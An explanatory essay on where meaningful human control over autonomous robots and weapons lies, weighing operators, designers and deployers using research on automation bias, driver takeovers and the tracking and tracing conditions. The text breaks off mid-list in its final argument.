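# Where meaningful human control over a robot resides: the operator, the designer, or both

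## What is meaningful human control, and which people could exercise it?

Meaningful human control is enough control over an autonomous system for people to prevent unacceptable harm and to answer for what the system does. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and writers on driverless cars and medical AI have since adopted it. Most of them agree that such control matters, but they disagree about whether it lies with the person watching the system, the people who built it, or some combination that includes whoever deployed it.

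Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, illustrates the problem with an invented case in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. In the near future, an MQ-9 Reaper drone equipped with AI detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote location and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operators receive an alert and a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating and has neither approved nor refused. With one second left, the drone fires, killing six noncombatants.

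The operator was supposed to decide but didn't. Trabucco points out that the developers and a campaign planner had already made decisions of their own. The planner had brought the drone into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. Presumably somebody had also decided what the drone would do if the operator didn't answer, though the scenario doesn't specify who. If that person had set the drone not to fire without an answer, the only consequence of the operator's hesitation would have been that the army missed a target.

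### Autonomy and the loop

An autonomous robot senses, selects an action and carries it out without a human command for each action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the US Department of Defense classifies its weapons by what the operator does, however sophisticated the technology is. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Fairly crude software can meet this definition. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's survey *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) found that the target-recognition software then in service matched sensor readings against a stored library of signatures, such as the shape and height of a tank, and could not learn new ones in the field.

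People usually describe the human's position in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. A human in the loop must approve each action. A human on the loop can override the robot. A human off the loop (or out of it) cannot intervene once the robot has started.

The real Reaper, unlike Trabucco's, has its crew in the loop. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the campaign group Article 36, reproduces a 2012 statement to Parliament in which the British government said that the aircraft was not autonomous and that every use of its weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. The Phalanx, a gun that warships carry against incoming missiles, belongs to a class of defences that crews generally supervise from on the loop. According to SIPRI, they use the autonomous mode only when an attack would come too fast for a person to respond. The operator of the Israeli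 Harpy is off the loop. After launch, the Harpy flies to an area its users chose in advance, searches there for enemy radar, and dives on what it finds. Of the 154 military systems with some autonomous targeting in SIPRI's dataset, 49 could engage a target without an operator's direct involvement, and 50 left that decision to a person.

These terms are useful but hard to apply consistently. Jason DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on the loop if it is only the management of speed and distance, even though the driver does exactly the same things in both cases. *Principles into Practice* describes the same problem with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that a pilot decides to launch and that then uses its own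 radar to find its way to the target. Even careful surveys can be inconsistent. SIPRI classifies one mode of the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, as "in the loop", yet describes an operator who supervises and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, which sounds much more like being on the loop.

Official definitions have not settled the question either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" systems with fully autonomous ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

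A bigger problem here is that the loop terms cover only the operator. Nobody picks the particular radar that a Harpy hits, but people choose the search area, write the rules that rank one target above another, and launch the weapon. DiNapoli rightly objects that talk of loops ignores this earlier human involvement. "Off the loop" means that no operator can intervene, and the label tends to hide the separate question of whether anyone else was in control.

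### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 a British defence minister assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The group Article 36 noticed that the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine was less reassuring. The doctrine described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and as legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war. "Human control" could evidently be interpreted very broadly, so Article 36 asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and in April 2013 it named three elements of such control.

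One requirement was that the operator and those who plan the attack know about the target area, why a given object has been identified as a target, what the mission is for and what the weapon will do in that area. Another was that a human operator take a positive action to start the attack. The last was that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

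Trabucco criticizes all three. She argues that commanders already have a legal duty to gather the information, that requiring a human action gives up the speed that makes autonomy worth having, and that accountability comes after the event and so cannot affect how the system behaves. Her point about information seems fair. Her point about accountability is weaker, because people who know they will answer for a result tend to take more care beforehand. Her own scenario weakens her objection about speed, because a rule requiring positive action would have stopped that strike, though the rule may or may not be worth the loss of speed.

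Article 36 (2016) based the idea of meaningful human control on two premises: that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding why, is not really in control. It deliberately left the word "meaningful" open to negotiation within those limits.

Diplomats quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control", and it was a major theme when states first discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in May 2014. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) describe this in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* and warn that without a clear definition the phrase risked becoming "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), asks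 what humans are supposed to control. Article 36 had specified individual attacks, but others were dropping those words, and the phrase could then refer to whole weapon systems or to their critical functions. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which, the Congressional Research Service notes, does not require manual control of the weapon.

The argument continued in November 2026. The Red Cross used the phrase "meaningful human control" in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), an appeal to states issued while a UN arms conference was meeting in Geneva. Three days later the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Magnus Løvold's *Russia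 and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

In 2018, two philosophers at Delft, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, redefined meaningful human control using a general theory of moral responsibility. Their account has a tracking condition (the system responds to the relevant human reasons) and a tracing condition (what it does leads back to a person who understands it). Neither condition mentions weapons, so both can be applied outside the arms debate. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, apply the concept to medicine and driving, with different people in control in each. In medicine, they want a doctor who disputes an AI diagnosis to be able to change it and have the change take effect, which gives the user control at the time of use. For cars, they want society to agree on whose safety comes first in a crash, which has to happen long before any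 particular crash.

### The people along the chain

Three roles matter most. The first is the designer, which here means anyone who shapes the robot before use: engineers, programmers, the specialists who choose its data and lay out its screens, and the maker that employs them. Months or years ahead, designers decide what the robot can sense, what it will treat as a target or an obstacle, and what it does when a radio link drops.

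The deployer, who in the military is the commander, decides where, when and for what purpose the robot is used. This choice matters a lot because the same weapon poses little risk to civilians over most of the open sea but a great deal in a city. The operator directs or supervises the robot while it works, and may have minutes or only fifteen seconds to make a decision.

These people differ in what they know as much as in when they act. Designers usually understand the machine best, but they have never seen the street where it will be used. The operator can see the street, or a picture of it, but may have only a rough idea of how the machine will process it. Deployers know the purpose of the mission but depend on others for much of the other information they need.

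The roles can overlap. Someone who buys a car with an automated driving mode both deploys and operates it, and a company that makes driverless cars and runs them as taxis is both designer and deployer. But when a hospital buys a surgical robot, the hospital is the deployer and the surgeon at the console is the operator, who may never meet anyone who designed the robot.

### Control during operation and control before it

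John McDermid, an engineer who directed a research programme on the safety of autonomous systems, distinguished two kinds of human control in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), and much of the dispute depends on this distinction. People can control a system while it operates, by stepping in and overriding it, or before it operates, by judging whether it is safe, ethical, legal and well enough understood to be used. He argued that when people lack the time, knowledge or skill to override a machine, control consists in deciding whether to let it run.

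Operational control means commanding, correcting or stopping the robot while it is working. Control by design comes earlier, through how people build the robot and what limits they build into it. McDermid gives an example of a built-in limit from finance, where computerised stock markets suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. No official has to notice the price and halt trading, because the people who chose the range have, in a sense, already made that decision.

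The deployer, who decides where a robot is used, does not fit neatly into the division between designers and operators. Choosing to use the robot in a desert rather than a town can prevent more harm than a design feature or a command given while it works. An account of control that covers only designers and operators omits this choice.

The distinction matters for blame as well as for safety. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine that people built and used causes harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. If only operational control counts, any robot that its operator cannot keep up with could create such a gap.

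### Three answers

On one view, control lies with the operator. Human Rights Watch argues in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that humans should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". In 2013, Article 36 wrote that somebody always sets the parameters of a mission, and that this alone "is clearly not sufficient human control". It later argued that the longer a weapon runs on its own and the larger the area it covers, the less anyone can predict what it will encounter, so a person has to judge each attack on the facts at the time.

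This view requires that the operator's judgment make a difference, but not that operators see everything with their own eyes. Horowitz and Scharre count a fighter pilot as having meaningful control even when the pilot has only seconds to decide and relies wholly on sensors and computers for information about the surroundings. Evidence that operators with a real veto catch the machine's mistakes in the time available would support the view, while evidence that they approve nearly everything or step in too late would undermine it. Such operators would fail Article 36's own standard, under which a person who presses the button on cue is not in control.

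Others hold that designers can also have control, without denying that operators sometimes do. On this view, if a robot reliably does what its designers intended and never does what they ruled out, people are governing its behaviour, even though they made their decisions earlier. The natural objection is that design only makes control possible. Someone who builds good brakes enables a driver to stop the car, but the driver is the one who stops it. Horowitz and Scharre treat design in roughly this way. They make proper design and testing one of three essential components of meaningful control, alongside informed, conscious decisions by operators, and its purpose is to keep the weapon controllable. A speed limiter that no driver can switch off is a harder case for the objection, because the designer's decision holds whatever the driver wants.

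So the designer's claim depends partly on what "control" means and partly on how machines behave. The claim is stronger if the limits hold in situations nobody tested, and weaker if a robot can stay within every limit and still do something that would have horrified its designers. Trabucco's drone, firing on a vehicle that was still in a remote area, may be an example of such a robot.

The remaining answer is that the designer and the operator share control. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to establish control in different ways at different stages of development and use. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, want mechanisms for control before, during and after the use of force. They say the main concern arises when force is used, but argue that it can't be fully addressed without also considering the design work beforehand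 and accountability afterward. They list as an open question how far human control can be programmed into a machine.

The view that control is shared deserves a little suspicion because it is the easiest answer to agree with. Several people can each have some control and still not have enough, even together, to prevent the harm. Trabucco, who wants attention on every stage of a weapon's life, is careful not to claim that the stages add up to meaningful control. The shared view gains support from cases where people averted harm only because the designer, deployer and operator each did something the others could not have done, but it loses support from cases where all three did their parts properly and people still died.

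## What does an operator need to control a robot, and do operators have it?

The main argument for giving control to the operator is that nobody else sees the current situation. A commander may approve a search area in the morning because it is empty, and a bus full of evacuees may drive into it at noon. If no one is watching, the approval still stands even though the area is no longer empty.

Another argument is that only a person can decide not to do what the plan calls for. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz argues that people can forgive, take pity or sacrifice themselves, and that no machine can. A soldier with a lawful target in view may still choose not to shoot. But the same freedom lets people shoot out of anger, so this is a stronger reason to think that a human decision matters morally than to expect it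 to be kinder.

Both arguments need an operator who is able to refuse, and whose refusal takes effect.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control three functions. It should work as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction doesn't lead to an attack on civilians or excessive collateral damage. It should secure the legal conditions for holding someone responsible if the weapon's behavior is unlawful. And it should ensure that a moral agent, rather than an artificial one, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

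A person or device can serve some of these functions but not others. An automatic cut-out might be an excellent fail-safe without being a moral agent. An operator who approves every proposal is a moral agent whom a court can question, but is useless as a fail-safe. This second case is worrying because the operator may take the blame for harm that he or she had little chance of preventing.

### Time, knowledge and skill

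According to McDermid's essay for the University of York, an operator needs time, knowledge and skill to override a machine. The operator must have enough time to understand what the system is about to do and to judge whether something else would be better. The fifteen seconds in Trabucco's drone scenario were plenty to press a button but not enough to reach a decision.

To control a robot, operators need to know the system's limitations, the likely consequences of an action and the ethical problems it might raise. They also need to know about the robot's surroundings, since an action that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another.

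McDermid adds the condition that this knowledge should be available independently of the system, through training or from separate sources. For example, a judge using software that recommends prison sentences can compare its recommendation with case law, which exists independently of the software. A person whose only information comes from the machine has nothing to compare it with, and McDermid warns that such a person may act like an automaton, "simply clicking 'OK'".

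Schwarz gives the example of a neural network that researchers trained to tell wolves from dogs. It learned to sort the pictures by their backgrounds, because the wolves were usually standing on snow. If it labeled a husky in the snow a wolf, anyone who saw the photograph could correct the mistake, but even an attentive person could not do so from the word "wolf" alone.

Independence has to allow for instruments, since pilots flying at night depend on them. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on a more useful distinction between sensors that extend human senses, such as a camera, and sensors whose software infers what an object is. They want operators to have access to the machine's sources of information in a form people can understand, and an explanation of why the machine proposes a particular action. In 2019 they acknowledged that deep neural networks mostly could not meet these demands, and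 concluded that weapons that didn't meet them were incompatible with meaningful human control.

Operators need the skill to carry out an intervention, and that skill depends on practice. McDermid points out that skills fade when people rarely use them, as may happen to drivers of highly automated cars. As automation improves, operators therefore get less practice and may become worse at handling the emergencies that remain.

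McDermid's list leaves out authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a condition for real oversight: overseers must know that they are allowed to override, and overriding must not harm their careers where managers count cases per hour. An operator with enough time, knowledge and skill may still approve a doubtful proposal if refusing it means missing a quota.

### Measuring the operator's share

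Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, tried to measure how much a human contributes to an outcome by asking how well an observer could predict the final action from the machine's part alone. If the observer could predict it perfectly, the human's contribution under this measure is zero.

The measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about how something will turn out. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is:

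H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Douer and Meyer then define the human's share of responsibility as a ratio:

Resp(Z) = H(Z / Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. The Y terms are the machine's measurements, its analysis and the action it selects. The numerator is the uncertainty about Z when all the Y terms are known, and the denominator is the uncertainty about Z when none of them are. For a weapon that labels objects and leaves the decision to a person, the ratio reduces to H(Z/Y) / H(Z), where Y is the label.

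Suppose such a weapon labels 50 objects as targets and 50 as harmless. In each group, the operator follows the label 49 times and goes against it once, which makes 50 attacks in total. Without the labels, an attack is therefore as uncertain as a coin toss, and H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the label can predict the operator's decision 98% of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14. The operator's share is therefore 14%. It would be zero if the operator never disagreed with the label, and 47% with five disagreements in each group.

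Douer and Meyer calculated the share for operators and machines of differing ability. When the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator to the difference between targets and other objects, the operator's share drops below 20%. Above three times, it is close to zero. Douer and Meyer assume a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how reliable the machine is. Such an operator ought to defer to the machine, so the low share isn't a result of laziness. The result is the same whether the operator is in the loop or on it, as long as time plays no part.

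The share rises again when the operator and the designers value outcomes differently. If their thresholds for attacking differ more than tenfold, the share with a machine three times as sensitive rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who cares much more about sparing civilians than the designers did has a reason to disregard even a very good machine.

The ratio measures how much influence operators have, not how well they decide, so an operator who ignored the labels and tossed a coin would score 100%. It also averages over all cases regardless of the stakes. An operator who followed the label 999 times in 1,000 and overruled it once, to save the evacuees on the bus, would score about 1%. Douer and Meyer call simplistic demands for a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". That seems right if the aim is to show that the human determines what happens, but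 an operator who is there as a fail-safe is supposed to do nothing most of the time.

### Do operators catch the machine's mistakes?

A human fail-safe has to work when the machine is wrong. The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People may act on bad advice or overlook a problem because no alarm went off. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which deals with pathologists, describes a strict measure of the first kind of error, the number of cases in which wrong advice from the system led a person to abandon a correct judgment.

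*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) used a similar design. The researchers asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then gave the cadets advice, which they said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries.

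In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

So most people resisted most of the bad advice, but both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. An operator who distrusts the machine can be as dangerous as one who always trusts it. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

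The cadets' advantage may come from training, but the experiment can't establish that because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. One result suggests that the cadets had better judgment and weren't just stubborn. They changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

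The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI more favourably.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real work, which included all four that found no bias. This is encouraging for surgeons and pilots, but less so for operators with quotas, whose incentives may be more like the online workers'.

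### Can operators take over in time?

The best evidence on timing comes from cars. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may look away from the road but must take over when the car requests it. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking.

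An earlier analysis of 520 cases put the average at 2.72 seconds, during which a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 76 metres. But the averages in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and in the longest of these times the car would cover 550 metres. Within studies, too, a minority of drivers typically took far longer than the rest, so a maker who allows for the average driver will leave some drivers without enough time.

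Giving drivers more warning helps only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given very little time tend to overreact, while those asked very early may take the request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add some extra time, which they consider promising but in need of further work.

A driver who has just touched the brake may not yet have the car under control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. The cars had partial automation, which steers and sets the speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 of the takeovers, leaving out those in which the driver was simply turning, changing lanes or stopping at a light.

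In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged, so many were evidently watching and stepped in on their own initiative. However, in 78.5% of 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, the safety margin shrank after the takeover. Wang and Zhou measured this margin as time to collision, the time the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds. When drivers braked, the margin was on average lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

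The drivers didn't necessarily make things worse, since a closing gap keeps closing until the brakes take effect, and the automation might have done no better. The data also cover only takeovers, so they leave out drivers who should have stepped in and never did. They do suggest that estimates of how much time a driver needs should add about a second to the reaction time.

### Feeling in control

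*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, May 2026) tested in a simulator whether drivers who feel in control actually are. The 24 participants overtook traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour, with automation helping to steer. In every automated trial, the car at some point headed for a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent the crash.

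The drivers used two kinds of automation for four trials each. In shared control, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time. In traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it resumed about a second after the driver let go.

Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster with shared control, a large difference. They also had a longer time to collision, by 0.35 standard deviations, and needed less force. Some of the difference in reaction time may be due to the measurement, because George and colleagues timed responses from different signals in the two modes. The result for time to collision doesn't have that problem and also favors shared control, though the effect is much smaller.

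George and colleagues expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings of control. Complacency probably doesn't explain this, because shared control had both the higher ratings and the faster reactions. They suggest that drivers who react late have to make bigger corrections, which makes them feel more in control. Whatever the reason, an operator's report of being in control is poor evidence that they are.

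Drivers also felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they were. Making people feel responsible for a machine is much easier than giving them the means to control it.

The study was small, and its participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from a university community. They had no pedals and knew that the automation might fail. Each trial lasted less than two minutes and included a failure, so the experiment couldn't test whether attention declines over hours in which nothing goes wrong. Such a decline is a serious worry for real operators. Schwarz recalls the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, in which the car's software failed to recognise a white trailer against a bright sky and the driver, who was relying on it, had become distracted.

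### Bad operators or bad designs?

Someone who favours operator control can reasonably reply that if people supervise badly, the fault may lie with the screens, training and working conditions they were given, and that better ones would produce better supervisors. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an army's standing procedures require soldiers to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting mistakes are attributable to the army and not to the soldiers' psychology.

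The evidence partly supports this reply. The same 24 people reacted faster with shared steering than with traded steering. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, drivers who were watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the car added a vibration. Adding a sound as well did not shorten the response time further. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, although training is only one possible explanation.

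These gains are limited. Half a second is less than the usual variation between drivers in the same experiment, so a slow driver with the better alert may still respond later than a quick driver with the worse one. Despite their training, the cadets rejected good advice as often as everyone else. Keeping operators busy so that they stay alert also has a drawback, because, as George and colleagues acknowledge, a system that needs more interventions may be less safe.

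Better design also does nothing about the problem Douer and Meyer identified. If the machine is far better than the operator at telling targets from bystanders, and the operator has no other source of information, a well-trained operator will defer to it and will usually be right to do so. Training can't give operators a reason to disagree with the machine, because that requires independent information or values that differ from the designers'.

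### What to rely on an operator for

Operators are most dependable when they are already engaged in the task, have a separate view of the scene, and have enough time to think. They can then notice that circumstances have changed since the planners did their work and call off an action that no longer makes sense. A surgeon at the console who watches the tissue directly is in roughly this position, as is a drone crew with a clear picture and several minutes to think.

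It is much less reasonable to expect someone who has been idle for an hour to intervene successfully within two or three seconds. Some people will manage it, but a safety measure that works only for the quicker drivers isn't adequate for the public. It is also unreasonable to expect operators to find errors in a machine's output when that output is all they can see.

Trabucco similarly writes in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* that operators have, in some ways, the least control of anyone involved, although only they can guide, observe and stop a weapon once it is in use. She wants designers and commanders to address as many of the operators' limitations as they can before the weapon is used.

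An organisation can test whether a particular operator is an effective fail-safe by slipping known errors into the machine's proposals during exercises and recording how many the operator stops, and how quickly. If the operator stops few of them, adding another approval button won't help. For such cases, McDermid advises that the more an operator's knowledge depends on the system, the more the assurance has to come from the system itself, before anyone switches it on.

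## Can a robot's designers be in control of what it later does?

Designers do much of the work that makes a robot safe before anyone switches it on, but that doesn't necessarily mean they control what it does afterwards. The most developed argument that they can be in control comes from the philosophy of free will, where philosophers have long studied what it takes to control an action.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends a theory of how people control their own actions to cover actions they carry out through machines. The theory is compatibilist, which means it allows people to be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, such as the state of the brain. Libertarians about free will think that responsibility requires a special human power to escape such causes. No machine has that power, so a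 libertarian may conclude that people lose responsibility for any decision they hand over to one. Compatibilists don't have to accept this conclusion, because they don't think responsibility requires that power.

Compatibilists require more than causation for responsibility, though. Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume held people responsible for acts that came from their own desires rather than from coercion. Later compatibilists think this is too simple, since the acts of someone with a serious mental disorder may also come from that person's desires. They require rational control, which means roughly that a good enough reason would have led the person to act differently.

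### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published the theory in 1998. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book, they say that, as a first approximation, people have guidance control of an action when it comes from their own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, usually ordinary thinking. Fischer and Ravizza later strengthened "weakly" to "moderately".

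*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) explains that a suitable mechanism leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. A person with a severe addiction has good reasons to stop taking the drug, but those reasons affect what he does in few circumstances, if any. He therefore lacks guidance control.

The mechanism must also be the person's own. People make it their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects, and they must have evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows how coins work and can't blame the coin afterwards. A brainwashed person may respond flexibly to reasons, but the mechanism isn't their own because somebody else put it there.

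A person can have guidance control without being able to do otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism gives an example. Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. A demon, Jerry Garcia, would make him continue if he were about to stop, but Zappa never is, so the demon never intervenes. Because Zappa couldn't have stopped, he lacks what Fischer calls regulative control. But he is playing for his own reasons, and Fischer counts him as responsible. To test whether Zappa's playing responds to reasons, Fischer leaves out the demon and asks what the process in Zappa's head would have done if Jimi Hendrix had asked him to play the guitar instead. If Zappa would have put the banjo down, the process is responsive.

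Guidance control depends on the process that produces an action, not on whether anyone could have intervened at the time. Once a Harpy is in the air, no operator can call off its attack, so nobody has regulative control over it, but somebody might still have guidance control.

### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt Fischer and Ravizza's conditions from one mind to people and machines. They draw on the view, influential in cognitive science, that the mind extends beyond the brain into the body and its tools. If an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which people act, the conditions should apply to the people and the machine together. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition.

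They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, including in situations that didn't arise. Suppose a woman is watching Federer play Nadal in the Wimbledon final. While she is in the kitchen, rain stops the match and the broadcaster shows last year's final, which Federer won. She comes back, sees Federer serving at match point, and switches off the television, certain that he is this year's champion. The match later resumes and he wins. Her belief was true and she had decent grounds for it, but she didn't know it, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

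Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to a system that a military officer uses to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the presence of children if both of these statements are true:

- If children were there, the system would indicate that they were.
- If no children were there, the system would not indicate that they were.

A broken detector that never reports children would be right about every empty building, but it would fail the test.

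They also require the system to track people's moral reasons, as well as the facts. If the presence of children is the officer's reason to hold fire, the system must hold fire when it detects children. In their definition, a system under meaningful human control is "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate the people from the effect. They want this responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable. They don't expect perfection, and accept that people will have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

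Their worked example is the classifier that sorted huskies from wolves by looking for snow. It passes the test if it meets three requirements:

- Shown a wolf, it answers "wolf".
- If it were shown a husky, in any of a wide variety of settings, it would not answer "wolf".
- If it were shown a wolf, in any of a wide variety of settings, it would answer "wolf".

The snow detector can meet the first requirement as long as the wolves are in snow. It fails the others because it tracks snow rather than the animal, so it would label a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf on grass a husky.

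Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a system that sorted new pictures of wolves and huskies "unfailingly" before someone noticed that it was relying on the snow. But in the original experiment, reported in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were right, and the two wrong ones were for a husky in the snow and a wolf without any.

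Ten of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After Ribeiro and colleagues showed them which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, only three still trusted it, and 25 mentioned the background. The experiment was small, but it shows that people with relevant training can look at a machine's results, including its mistakes, and still not see what it is tracking. A designer who has checked only how often the robot is right doesn't yet know whether it meets the tracking condition.

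Whether an instrument tracks something can also depend on what its users know. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a fuel gauge that always shows 10% too much. It works well enough for a crew who know about the error and misleads a new crew who don't.

They compare a system that fails the tracking condition to a person acting under the influence of a powerful drug or a phobia. The person's mind causes the behaviour but doesn't control it in the way responsibility requires. Likewise, designers cause much of what a robot does, but that alone doesn't put them in control of it.

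### Tracing

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk to control the car. People still hold him responsible because he was sober when he chose to drink, and he knew that he would be driving and that this was dangerous. Philosophers say that his responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea instead, responsibility would not trace back to him.

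Responsibility for an act sometimes traces back to someone other than the person who performs it. In a well-known example, a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that responsibility for the death traces to the captain, who created the choice, rather than to Jim. Designers are often in a similar position to the captain, though usually with better motives, because they determine which choices an operator will face.

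Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system but can override it. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that pilots should check beforehand, or have someone check for them, that their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips the check and then can't avoid a collision may be to blame for getting into that position. But no pilot can check everything, and pilots rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them did the work badly, responsibility may trace back to that person instead.

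Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks possible, and not unduly difficult.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, deploying or operating the system to be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have. That same person must also be in a position to understand that people may justifiably hold him or her to account for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers understand only the machine and the commanders understand only that they will take the blame.

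Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want this rule to ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome, as well as to identify who is responsible if one occurs. People who expect to answer for a machine they understand are more likely to prevent harm.

### Where the designer comes in

The tracking condition requires a system to track human reasons but doesn't specify whose. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else, such as its designers or the legislators who regulate it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a driverless car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and possibly not a particular driver's eccentric reading of them. (Whose reasons ought to count when people disagree is a separate question.) Similarly, the person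 with the understanding that the tracing condition requires may belong to the system's "design history or use context".

The case for control by design then looks like this:

1. A person controls an action, in the sense that responsibility requires, if the action comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is the person's own.
2. Such a mechanism can include a machine as well as the person's brain.
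3. A mechanism that includes a robot responds to reasons if it meets the tracking condition, and it is a particular person's own if what it does traces back to that person's understanding.
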